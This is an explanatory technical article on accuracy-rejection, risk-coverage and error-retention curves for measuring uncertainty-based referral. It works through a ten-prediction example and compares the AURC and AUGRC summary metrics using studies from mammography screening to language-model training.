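# Accuracy-Rejection and Retention Curves for Measuring Uncertainty-Based Referral

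## What do accuracy-rejection, risk-coverage and retention curves show?

In uncertainty-based referral, a predictive model handles the cases where it is most certain and passes the rest to a human expert or another system. Researchers also call this classification with a reject option, selective classification, or abstention. Accuracy-rejection, risk-coverage and error-retention curves plot how the error of this arrangement changes as the model refers more cases. All three use a list of predictions, a record of which ones were wrong, and a score that ranks the predictions by uncertainty. They differ in how they count the referred cases.

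*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of uncertainty-based referral in Dutch breast cancer screening. Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center used 41,469 past mammograms to test a scheme in which an AI model would read every exam first. The model estimated the probability of malignancy and, separately, how uncertain that probability was. If the uncertainty was low enough, the model's decision to declare the exam normal or recall the woman for more tests stood. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The researchers set the cut-offs on half of the women and tested the scheme on the other half. The model decided 38% of the exams without a radiologist. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 exams, compared with 23.9 under ordinary double reading, and the cancer detection rate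 was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7.

The uncertainty estimate clearly carried some information. Among the exams that the model decided alone, a randomly chosen cancer got a higher malignancy probability than a randomly chosen healthy exam 96% of the time, compared with 87% among the uncertain exams. But the 38% comes from a single cut-off. A stricter cut-off would have sent more exams to the radiologists and a looser one fewer, and we can't tell from one figure how either would have changed the errors. Drawing a curve means trying every cut-off.

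### Terms and formulas

The *predictor* is the model that produces an answer for each case. The *uncertainty score* is a number used to rank those answers from least to most uncertain (a *confidence score* ranks them in reverse). The system retains a prediction if its uncertainty score is at or below the *threshold* and refers the case otherwise. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the usual design when the decision to refer depends on the predictor's output, and notes that the score often needs only to rank the cases accurately. Doubling every score and the threshold, for example, doesn't change which cases are referred.

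Take $n$ cases. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on case $i$, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and let $g_i$ be 1 if the system retains the prediction and 0 if it refers the case. Then

$$\text{coverage: } \phi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i \qquad \text{selective risk: } R = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i g_i}{\sum_i g_i} \qquad \text{joint risk: } J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i g_i = \phi R$$

Coverage is the share of cases where the model's own prediction is used, and one minus coverage is the referral rate. Selective risk is the average error on the retained cases. Joint risk, which some papers call generalized risk, is the total error on the retained cases divided by the number of *all* cases. The first two formulas are sample versions of the population averages defined in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010). For a temperature forecast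 rather than a diagnosis, $\ell_i$ can be the squared error, and the formulas otherwise stay the same.

Researchers use three terms for the uncertainty that the score should measure. Total uncertainty is all the uncertainty about the outcome of a case. Aleatoric uncertainty is the part that comes from noise in the data, as when two patients with identical scans have different diseases. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that comes from limits in what the model has learned, and it is typically high for a scan unlike any in the training data.

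One common way to get a score is to train several models, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. For *Shifts*, a collection of datasets for testing models under unfamiliar conditions, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) trained ten models from different random seeds to forecast air temperature. Each model predicted a mean and a variance. The score is the variance of the ten means plus the mean of the ten variances, so it rises with both the disagreement between the models (roughly, epistemic uncertainty) and the noise they predict (roughly, aleatoric uncertainty). Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from a single network. Dropout switches off random units of the network during training. If the user leaves it on at prediction time and runs the same input many times, the outputs vary, and their spread serves as the score.

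### Ten predictions, three curves

Suppose a model classifies ten scans and gets three wrong. The table lists the scans in order of the model's confidence, highest first, with the errors at positions 4, 8 and 10. Each row gives the results if the model retains every scan down to that row and refers the rest.

| Position | Prediction | Coverage | Errors retained | Accuracy on retained | Selective risk | Joint risk |
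|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 1 | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 1 | 83.3% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 1 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | wrong | 80% | 2 | 75% | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | right | 90% | 2 | 77.8% | 22.2% | 20% |
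| 10 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 70% | 30% | 30% |

The *accuracy-rejection curve* plots accuracy on only the retained cases against the referral rate. With all ten scans retained, accuracy is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Referring the last three, for 70% coverage, raises it to 6 out of 7, or 85.7%. Referring five lowers it to 4 out of 5, or 80%, even though the only change is that the doctor receives two more scans.

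The *risk-coverage curve* contains the same information. It plots selective risk (one minus the accuracy on retained cases) against coverage (one minus the referral rate). The three selective risks are 30%, 14.3% and 20%.

The *error-retention curve* keeps the referred cases in the denominator and scores them as correct. Malinin and colleagues build it by replacing the model's predictions with the true labels, starting with the most uncertain, and measuring the error over the whole data set after each replacement. The result is the joint risk, which here is 3 errors in 10 at full coverage and 1 in 10 at both 70% and 50% coverage. They interpret the curve as the combined performance of a model and a human it can consult on hard cases. The assumption that the human never errs is optimistic, since double reading by radiologists caught 88.9% of the cancers on the Dutch exams where the AI was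 certain.

Only the retention curve can never rise as more cases go to the expert, because its denominator is fixed at ten and each referral either removes an error from the numerator or leaves the numerator unchanged. Selective risk can rise because its denominator shrinks with each referral. When the system refers position 7, a correct prediction, the error at position 4 is the only one left, and selective risk rises from 1/7 to 1/6.

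A formula for this is older than most of the literature on the subject. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), let $q$ be the probability that the next case to leave is a wrong one. With $\rho$ for the referral rate, their slope for selective risk is

$$\frac{dR}{d\rho} = \frac{R - q}{1-\rho}$$

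The curve falls when the cases being referred are wrong more often than those that remain ($q > R$), and rises when they are wrong less often. It is flat when the two error rates are equal, as they are on average under random referral. The joint risk curve has slope $-q$, so it can only fall or stay level, because $q$ is a probability.

Accuracy dipped between 70% and 50% coverage because the two extra scans referred to the doctor were ones the model had classified correctly. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, sort cases into four groups: right and retained, wrong and retained, right and referred, and wrong and referred. The ten scans fall into these groups as 6, 1, 1 and 2 at 70% coverage, and as 4, 1, 3 and 2 at 50%. Condessa et al. argue that if two ways of referring leave the same number of errors with the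 model, the one that refers fewer cases is better, provided the penalty for a referral is above zero and no greater than the penalty for an error. By that standard, the doctor's work on the two extra scans was wasted. The retention curve is flat over that stretch because no error was removed. The accuracy-rejection curve falls there, which a reader could easily take to mean that extra referral let more errors through.

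The curves also behave differently when the model retains almost no cases. When every case is referred, joint risk is zero, but selective risk is zero divided by zero, so its value is set by convention, usually to zero (100% accuracy). Just before that point, selective risk depends on only one or two cases. If the model had been wrong on its most confident scan, selective risk at 10% coverage would have been 100%, and joint risk 10%.

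### Where the curves came from

The trade-off behind the curves comes from work on machines that read print. In 1957 C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published a design for recognizing characters in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents (reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). Print smudges and sensors pick up noise, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. He assigned a loss to each outcome, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading, and looked for the system with the smallest expected loss. As an alternative, he proposed minimizing the error rate at a given rejection rate, which means finding the lowest possible point on an error-reject curve at that rejection rate.

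Chow returned to the problem in 1970 and derived a general relation between error and rejection, along with an optimal rule, which rejects a case if the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. The rule is optimal when those probabilities are exactly right. The retained cases nearest the threshold are then the most likely errors, so $q$ is never below $R$ and selective risk falls steadily, on average over many cases, as more cases are rejected. Real models only estimate the probabilities, so these results are not guaranteed for them.

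By 1992 researchers were comparing whole curves. The Geist and Wilkinson report covers a conference at which more than two dozen systems classified 58,646 handwritten digits. Most entrants also submitted a confidence value for each digit, and Geist and Wilkinson used only the order of those values. Krzanowski, Fieldsend and colleagues, in *Confidence in classification*, credit Battiti and Colla (1994) with the idea of comparing classifiers by plotting accuracy against rejection, and they applied it to Bayesian classifiers. Their method samples many plausible classifiers instead of fitting one, and counts how many agree on each case. If fewer than, say, 80% agree, the case counts as "unsure". They then plot the confident mistakes, as a share of all cases, against the share held back. This plots joint risk against referral rate, so it is the error-retention curve with its horizontal axis reversed.

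The name "accuracy-rejection curve" comes from *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2010). The paper deals with diagnosis from microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, where a study might have a few dozen patients. Researchers in this field usually picked the classifier with the highest accuracy on all samples and assumed it would still be the best once it could decline to classify the doubtful ones. Nadeem and colleagues were the first in their field to test this assumption, and they found that it did not hold. They also wrote that nobody had yet published a comparison of classifiers with reject options, but the NIST report had done so eighteen years earlier.

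In the same year, El-Yaniv and Wiener supplied the terms "risk" and "coverage" and asked which combinations of the two a learning method can achieve. They marked two extremes on a plot of risk and coverage: ordinary learning, which has the lowest risk attainable with full coverage, and what they call perfect learning, which has the highest coverage attainable with zero risk. The best possible trade-off is a curve between these two points.

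Their strategy for perfect learning works like an ensemble of every candidate rule that fits the training data, and it retains a case only if all of these rules give the same answer. If the true rule is among the candidates, no retained prediction can be wrong. With a finite set of candidates, the share of cases referred shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With an infinite set such as the linear classifiers, there are data distributions on which any learner that guarantees zero risk must refer every case. These results assume noise-free data, in which identical scans always have the same diagnosis. Medical data don't meet this assumption, so the results are best read as showing what referral based on disagreement can achieve under ideal conditions.

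### Reading a curve

At full coverage, no case has gone to the expert, so the curve's height is the model's base error (or base accuracy) and doesn't depend on the uncertainty score. A model can start lower than other models on a risk curve and still gain little from referral. In the digit test, the system with the lowest base error, about 1.6%, had a curve that flattened after very few rejections, and its further rejections were no better than picking digits at random.

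The slope is easiest to read on the retention curve, where it equals the share of newly referred cases that the model got wrong. Krzanowski and colleagues report figures for the Pima data set, a two-class problem. When they required 80% of the sampled classifiers to agree, the method held back 2.6% of cases, and confident errors made up 20.8% of all cases. When they required 99%, the method held back 6.8%, and confident errors fell to 18.8%. Referring about four points more cases removed about two points of error, so the model had got about half of the additional cases wrong.

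The curves usually flatten as more cases are referred. Geist and Wilkinson found that, for nearly all their systems, the share of errors among newly rejected items fell exponentially as rejection increased. For the entry ATT_1, their fitted values imply that about 60% of the first digits rejected were errors, but only about 23% of those rejected next once the system had already rejected 5%.

A steep slope can also be misleading. One entrant in the same test submitted an illegal character as its answer to many doubtful digits and then rejected them, so 90% of the digits it rejected were deliberately wrong. This made its rejection look very efficient but raised its base error. A milder form of this occurred when Geist classified 10,000 of the digits by eye. He typed a question mark for each digit he found ambiguous, and these counted as errors, so his base error was 1.57%, about the same as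 the best machine's. Rejecting the question marks, which made up only 1.22% of the digits, lowered his error to 0.35%, less than a quarter of the lowest machine error at that rejection rate. He could have lowered his base error somewhat by guessing, but the drop was mostly real because he classified nearly all the digits he felt sure of correctly.

Nadeem and colleagues distinguish three relationships between two curves on the same plot: the curves may cross, start together and diverge as the referral rate grows, or stay about the same distance apart. In 90 simulated experiments with five types of classifier, they counted 43 instances of crossing, 64 of diverging and 22 of even spacing (one experiment can contain several pairs of curves). Only even spacing fits the old assumption that ranking classifiers without referral is enough to choose between them.

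One of Nadeem and colleagues' examples compares a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary, with a random forest, which averages many decision trees. With no referral, the support vector machine had an accuracy of about 87% and the random forest 85%, but at a 50% referral rate the random forest was ahead. They go too far in saying that, when two curves cross, the classifier that is more accurate after the crossing "outperforms" the other, and in recommending it. That classifier is less accurate at referral rates below the crossing, so it would be a bad choice for a clinic that can refer only a few samples.

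If the required accuracy is known, a reader can move horizontally across the accuracy-rejection plot at that height and choose the classifier that reaches it with the least referral. If the acceptable referral rate is known, the reader can move vertically at that rate and choose the most accurate classifier. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* formalizes these choices for a single system. One strategy maximizes coverage while keeping selective risk within a target, and the other minimizes selective risk while keeping coverage above a minimum. In the ten-scan example, a target of at most 15% selective risk leads to 70% coverage. A minimum of 50% coverage also leads to 70% coverage, because selective risk is lower there than at 50%. If a hospital treated the minimum as an instruction to refer half its scans, it would send three correctly classified scans to the doctor instead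 of one and have a higher error rate on the rest.

Either choice fixes a single operating point, like the 38% in the mammography study, and for a clinic with a known budget the rest of the curve hardly matters. Someone comparing methods in general has no such budget and needs the whole curve, or an average over it such as the area underneath. However, Condessa and colleagues point out that some systems learn to classify and reject in one step and must be retrained for every new referral rate. Such systems produce only a few scattered points instead of a whole curve.

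*Performance visualization spaces for classification with rejection option* (Hanczar, 2019) shows that joining such points with straight lines on a plot of error against rejection makes the classifier look better than it is. In the ten-scan example, selective risk is 30% at full coverage and 14.3% at 70%, so a straight line gives 22.1% at 85%. A system that reached 85% coverage by tossing a coin between the two thresholds for each scan would retain 8.5 scans and 2 errors on average, a selective risk of 23.5%. Its joint risk would be 20%, which is exactly on the straight line between 30% and 10%, so points on the retention curve can be joined with straight lines.

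## How is a curve reduced to one number, and what does the number reward?

The usual summary of a curve is its average height over all coverages, which equals the area under the curve because coverage runs from 0 to 1. The two common summaries are the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk, and the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which is the average joint (or generalized) risk. Lower is better for both. They usually rank two systems in the same order, but not always, and researchers have argued since 2024 about which one to trust when the rankings differ.

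### Computing the two areas

Put $n$ cases in order of confidence, highest first. Let $R_k$ be the selective risk and $J_k$ the joint risk when the system retains the $k$ most confident cases. Then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k \qquad\qquad \text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} J_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{k}{n}\,R_k$$

In the ten-scan example, the selective risks add up to 1.53 and the joint risks to 1.10, so AURC is 0.153 and AUGRC is 0.110. AUGRC can never exceed AURC, because joint risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage, which is at most one. AUGRC is also the probability that the system gets a randomly chosen test case wrong but retains it, when the threshold is the confidence of a second randomly chosen case.

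AURC came first. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed it because researchers had no agreed way to decide which of two confidence scores was better. Some groups used scoring rules that treat the score as a probability, and others used the area under an ROC curve. Geifman and his co-authors cared only about the order of the cases, and they wanted to judge that order by what happens when a system uses it to refer. They took every confidence value in the test set as a threshold, computed the selective risk at each one, and averaged. For a network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, selective risk was about 29% at full coverage and 6% at half coverage, and AURC combined 10,000 such points. (Their main measure was the excess AURC, or E-AURC, which subtracts the lowest AURC that any ordering of the same predictions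 could reach.)

A year later, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) argued for AURC as the primary metric. The main rival was the failure AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction is more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Failure AUROC does not measure how many cases the system refers, even though each referral takes an expert's time or a bigger model's computing power.

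Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) named AUGRC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* and proposed it as a replacement for AURC. The same quantity was already in use as R-AUC, the area under the error-retention curve, which Malinin and colleagues reported for their weather, translation and driving data. The two areas are equal as long as the referred cases count as error-free, because the height of the error-retention curve is then the joint risk $J_k$. Traub and colleagues note that the two kinds of curve correspond. If a study counted a real radiologist's mistakes on the referred cases, its retention curve would lie above the joint risk.

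Papers also differ in how they add up the points, which matters for small data sets. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines, starts at a coverage of $1/n$, and divides by the width of the range. That gives 0.154 for the ten scans, or 0.138 without the division. For joint risk, straight lines starting from zero give 0.095 instead of 0.110. This gap is the base error divided by $2n$, so it would be negligible in a test set of ten thousand, but a reader who compared 0.095 from one paper with 0.110 from another could mistake it for a real improvement. To handle ties, *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over random orderings of the tied cases, so the result doesn't depend on their order in the file.

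### How much each error counts

Both areas are also sums over the errors, and in that form it is easier to see what they reward. Take an error at position $k$. It has no effect until the system retains $k$ cases, and from then on it is always there. When the system retains $t$ cases, the error adds $1/t$ to selective risk and $1/n$ to joint risk. Averaged over all $n$ coverages, its contributions are

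$$\text{to AURC: } \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{k}+\frac{1}{k+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{to AUGRC: } \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{n-k+1}{n}$$

(The appendix to the AUGRC paper mistakenly has $n-k-1$ in place of $n-k+1$, which would give the least confident error a negative contribution.) In the ten-scan example, the error at position 4 contributes 0.110 to AURC and 0.07 to AUGRC, while the error at position 10 contributes 0.01 to each. Getting scan 4 right or moving it down the order could lower either area, so both areas reward accuracy and ranking quality together.

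For a large data set the sums become integrals. Let $G$ be the share of cases that are no more confident than the error. The system retains the error at every coverage from $1-G$ up to 1, so its weight is

$$\text{in AURC: } \int_{1-G}^{1}\frac{d\phi}{\phi} = -\ln(1-G) \qquad\qquad \text{in AUGRC: } \int_{1-G}^{1} d\phi = G$$

Each area is the average, over all cases, of this weight times the loss.

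| Cases no more confident than the error ($G$) | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.999 |

The two weights are close among the uncertain cases and far apart among the most confident. The AUGRC weight never exceeds 1, while the maximum AURC weight grows without limit as the test set gets larger. For $n$ cases, that maximum is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$, which is 2.9 for ten cases and 9.8 for ten thousand. With ten thousand cases, a single error on the most confident case therefore raises AURC as much as 93 errors at the 10% mark, but raises AUGRC only as much as ten such errors.

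Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues derived the logarithmic weight in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2025) and showed that it averages exactly one over all cases. They describe AURC as a redistribution of the ordinary error rate that keeps the total weight the same but moves much of it to the cases where the model is most confident. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) compares this weighting to that of the inverse focal loss, a training loss that puts extra weight on examples where the model is confident.

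The steepness arises because selective risk divides the errors by the number of accepted predictions, which shrinks as coverage falls. One error raises selective risk a hundred times as much at 1% coverage as at full coverage, and AURC weights both coverages equally.

### Three systems that the two areas rank differently

Traub and colleagues demonstrate the effect of the weights with three confidence scores on twenty predictions, but ten predictions are enough to reproduce it. In this smaller example, systems A and B each get two predictions wrong, and system C gets three wrong.

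| System | Positions of the errors | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9 | 80% | 0.4375 | 0.314 | 0.12 |
| B | 4, 6 | 80% | 0.4375 | 0.174 | 0.12 |
| C | 3, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.381 | 0.292 | 0.19 |

Failure AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one error and one correct prediction, in which the error is more uncertain. A has two errors and eight correct predictions, which makes 16 pairs. Its error at position 1 is more uncertain than none of the correct predictions, and its error at position 9 is more uncertain than seven of them, so its failure AUROC is 7/16. For B the counts are three and four, which also gives 7/16. A and B have the same accuracy, failure AUROC and AUGRC, but A's AURC is almost twice B's. C has lower accuracy and a lower failure AUROC than A, but a better AURC.

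Counting swaps between neighbours explains why A and B tie on AUGRC but differ on AURC. Turning A into B moves the error at position 1 down past three correct predictions and the error at position 9 up past three. Each swap changes AUGRC by the same amount, 0.01 in this example, so the two moves cancel. A swap between positions $k$ and $k+1$ changes AURC by $1/(10k)$, so the three swaps near the top lower it by 0.183, while the three near the bottom raise it by only 0.043.

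The selective risks show where in the curve the differences arise.

| Coverage | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 70% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 42.9% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 30% |

C's better AURC comes entirely from coverages of 10% and 20%. From 30% upwards it never does better than A, and from 50% upwards it does clearly worse. A clinic that planned to let the model decide at least 30% of scans would have no reason to choose C.

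Between 60% and 80% coverage, A has half the selective risk of B, so a clinic that wants to refer 20% to 40% of its scans should choose A. But B has the better AURC, and the two tie on AUGRC.

Selective risk and joint risk rank systems the same way at any single coverage, because joint risk is selective risk multiplied by that coverage. If one system's curve is lower than another's at every coverage, its area is smaller under both kinds of risk. The two areas can rank systems differently only if the curves cross, and the ranking then depends on how much each part of the curve counts in the average.

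### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues distinguish selective risk, the probability that a prediction is wrong *given that* the system has accepted it, from joint risk, the probability that a prediction is wrong *and* the system accepts it. They call the latter event a silent failure. Selective risk is appropriate, in their view, for a system with a fixed threshold, where a patient can use it to judge how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong, but they object to averaging it over thresholds. They argue that someone developing a method hasn't yet decided which cases to accept, and should count silent failures among all incoming cases.

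They then set out five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

1. It responds to both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking quality of its confidence score.
2. It improves whenever one of these improves and the other stays fixed.
3. It measures ranking quality by the number of swaps needed to reach the best order, as the failure AUROC does.
4. It works with any confidence score, including one that comes from outside the classifier.
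5. It works with any measure of error, for example one that corrects for rare classes.

In their assessment, AUGRC meets all five, while AURC fails the second and third. They add that graded errors could make AURC's overweighting worse, because a large loss at the top of the order would also get a large weight. The failure AUROC ignores accuracy and handles only right-or-wrong errors.

The requirements settle less than this scorecard suggests. The third requires every swap to count equally, so any metric with a curved weight fails it by definition, but whether the weight should be curved is the point in dispute. The second depends on how ranking quality is measured. C beats A on AURC despite a worse ranking only if failure AUROC is the measure of ranking. Correcting any error lowers AURC, and so does moving any error below a correct prediction, so in this plainer sense AURC is monotonic.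 The example of A and C does show that AURC can rank two models in the opposite order from both accuracy and failure AUROC. That should still worry anyone who uses AURC to pick a model, because the reversal here depended on coverages that few people would use.

Traub and colleagues used an existing benchmark to test how much the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters in practice. They compared 13 confidence scores on six image data sets, including tissue slides, wildlife photographs and house numbers. From each test set they drew 500 bootstrap samples, which are new test sets of the same size made by drawing cases with replacement. They ranked the 13 scores on every sample, once by AURC and once by AUGRC, and averaged the ranks for each metric. The top three scores differed between the two metrics on five of the six data sets. Significance tests on pairs of scores indicated that each metric's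 ranking was stable, so Traub and colleagues attribute the differences to the metrics and not to chance in the test data.

Some of these changes are small. On the tissue slides, four scores have AUGRCs between 0.00346 and 0.00347, so almost any change of metric could reorder them. In the main comparison, Traub and colleagues also selected some training settings, such as whether to use dropout, separately for each metric, so the two rankings sometimes involve different networks. Their appendix ranks the scores on the original test sets using the same networks for both metrics. In that comparison, switching from AURC to AUGRC brings a new score into the top three on only two of the six data sets. The change is large on one of them, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), where a score called DG-Res rises from eighth place to third.

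Traub and colleagues compare DG-Res with MCD-PE. DG-Res comes from DeepGamblers, a training method that gives the network an extra output for abstaining. MCD-PE is the entropy of the average prediction under Monte Carlo dropout. The DG-Res system had higher accuracy and a higher failure AUROC, but MCD-PE had the better AURC. Just a few of the DG-Res system's 446 test errors account for this reversal. Its four most confident errors produce four sharp peaks in the selective risk curve below about 27% coverage. Traub and colleagues found that the most confident errors of both systems involved photographs that were highly ambiguous or mislabeled.

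The photographs are stronger evidence against AURC than the count of changed rankings. When a good model is very confident and the label disagrees, the label is more likely to be wrong than it is for an average error. So AURC gives the most weight to the errors least likely to be real. In medicine, where the reference diagnosis often comes from a reader who can be mistaken, a few bad labels could decide which of two close systems scores better. AUGRC also counts these bad labels, but gives each at most twice the average weight.

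### The case for AURC

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes AURC as the expected performance when the target coverage is drawn uniformly at random. A uniform distribution is a reasonable neutral assumption for a designer who has no idea how many cases the eventual user will refer.

AUGRC also averages selective risk, but with weights proportional to coverage. Joint risk is coverage times selective risk, so AUGRC equals half of this weighted average. This weakens the claim that selective risk is unsuitable for averaging. AURC gives more weight to low coverage than AUGRC does. In the Dutch mammography study, the model decided 38% of the exams. Coverages below that level receive 38% of the weight in AURC and 14% in AUGRC. Neither weighting suits every purpose. Performance at low coverage matters little to a screening programme that hopes to automate most of its reading,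 but it is all that matters to a hospital that would trust a model with only the clearest tenth of its scans.

That hospital also has a good reason to look at selective risk. At 10% coverage, system A retains a single prediction, which is wrong, so its selective risk is 100%. Its joint risk is only 10% because it rejects the other 90% of cases. A person who receives an accepted prediction faces the selective risk, and Traub and colleagues agree that this is the figure to give them.

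Some researchers want the extra weight that AURC puts on confident errors. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses AURC to train language models. The model states its confidence with each answer, and the training procedure ranks a large pool of answers by confidence. Each answer's AURC weight then becomes a reward if the answer is right and a penalty if it is wrong. AURC alone would only penalize errors, which gives the model little to learn from. After training on questions that require combining several facts, a seven-billion-parameter model had an AURC of 0.44 on similar questions, compared with 0.56 after training for correct answers alone and 0.51 when a reward for well-calibrated confidence was added. On the most confident tenth of the questions, accuracy was 66.0% with the AURC method, 45.5% with training for correct answers alone, and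 53.5% with the added calibration reward. Accuracy at full coverage was about the same for all three, so most of the gain came from better ranking.

Luo and colleagues call the AURC weighting "sensible" because a confident answer stays in the retained set as the threshold rises, while an uncertain one soon drops out. This argument supports only the AUGRC weight, $G$, which is exactly the share of thresholds that an answer survives. The additional weight in AURC comes from the shrinking denominator and needs a different defence, for instance that users rely more on very confident answers and check them less. That may well be true, but the logarithm in the AURC weight isn't based on any measurement of this. Their experiment shows that AURC works as a training signal, but not that the steeper weight was necessary, since they didn't train with the AUGRC weight for comparison.

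A metric can directly include the fact that some errors do more harm than others. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a separate penalty to a wrong answer on each of 15,000 questions, so that a wrong drug dose counts for more than a wrong algebra exercise. It keeps the highest-scoring answers, replaces the rest with refusals, and averages the resulting utility over all coverages. The weights in this average fall linearly with rank, as in AUGRC, and the penalty accounts for the severity of each error. This separates an error's severity from the model's confidence in it. AURC conflates the two, although a model's confidence in a mistake is a poor guide to the harm the mistake will do.

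For many comparisons, the choice of summary number doesn't matter. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that rejects bad image captions and labels by checking each prediction against similar examples from a reference collection. It reports that AURC and AUGRC "lead to the same conclusions", with the new method beating the version without the reference collection on both. We would expect this agreement when one curve lies below the other almost everywhere, so it is little evidence that the two measures agree when methods perform similarly.

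On SugarCrepe, a test of matching images to captions, they report an AUGRC of 0.189 and an AURC of 0.162 for the smaller baseline. AUGRC cannot exceed AURC for the same predictions, so at least one figure must come from different predictions, a different scale or a mistake. The result therefore only weakly supports the idea that the metrics are interchangeable.

### Partial areas and fixed operating points

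Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for developers who know roughly how many cases users will refer. It averages only over the relevant range of coverage or risk. Between 60% and 80% coverage, the average joint risk is 10% for system A and 20% for system B, so they no longer tie. Between 10% and 30% coverage, A's average is still 10%, but B's is zero. The choice between averaging selective risk and joint risk matters less as the range narrows, because coverage varies less within it.

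The range can be narrowed to a single operating point, and many recent papers report a few of these beside the area. *ShiftGuard* gives selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which covers identifying molecules from mass spectra, instead reports the coverage that each score achieves at a given target risk. This is closer to how a laboratory would choose a threshold, since it is more likely to know what error rate it can accept than what share of its samples a model should handle.

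The area and the operating point can disagree in real data too. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a referral rule that had the better area but would have been the wrong choice for anyone working at 80% coverage, because it was better at coverages of 50% to 70% and worse at 80%. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare diseases, compares two ways of reading confidence from the same predictor. In one test, one of them did better when scored over the whole curve, while the other did better by 8.2 percentage points at a 10% operating point, though there were too few data to settle either difference. The paper also warns against treating AUGRC as independent evidence alongside the failure AUROC. When two scores rank the same predictions, accuracy is the same for both, so AUGRC ranks the scores in the same order as the failure AUROC.

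Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a good AURC does not guarantee good performance at a particular target risk, as their medical test shows. They set a target of 75% accuracy on medical licensing questions for the models trained on general questions, which got 57% to 59% right at full coverage. For each model, they chose a threshold on 1,272 questions and applied it to another 1,273. The AURC-trained model met the target on the second set, with 78.9% accuracy, but retained only 3.0% of the questions, about 38. The model trained for calibrated confidence reached 81.0% accuracy on the first set but missed the target on the second, where it retained about 18 questions and got 72.2% of them right.

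## How can ranking quality be told apart from base accuracy?

Since AURC and AUGRC reward accuracy and ranking quality together, a low value on its own doesn't show which of the two a system is good at. For AUGRC, Traub and colleagues derive a formula for how accuracy and ranking combine. With $A$ for the failure AUROC and acc for the base accuracy,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A)\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$$

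To see where this comes from, draw two test cases at random. AUGRC is the probability that the model gets the first one wrong and is more confident about it than about the second. Both cases are wrong with probability $(1-\text{acc})^2$, and the first is then the more confident half of the time, which gives the last term. The first is wrong and the second right with probability $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$, and the wrong one is then the more confident with probability $1-A$. (In a small test set, the sum over coverages adds a further $(1-\text{acc})/2n$. The formula gives 0.095 for the ten scans, and this correction brings it to 0.110.)

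Suppose one model is 95% accurate but has a random uncertainty score, so $A = 0.5$ and its AUGRC is 0.025. Another model is 70% accurate and ranks its errors perfectly, so $A = 1$ and its AUGRC is 0.045. The first model has the better (lower) AUGRC, although its uncertainty score is useless for deciding what to refer. This would be true with nearly any score, since the first model's AUGRC only reaches 0.045 if its failure AUROC drops to about 0.08, meaning it is usually more confident when it is wrong. If both models have a failure AUROC of 0.8, their AUGRCs are 0.011 and 0.087, an eightfold difference that comes entirely from accuracy.

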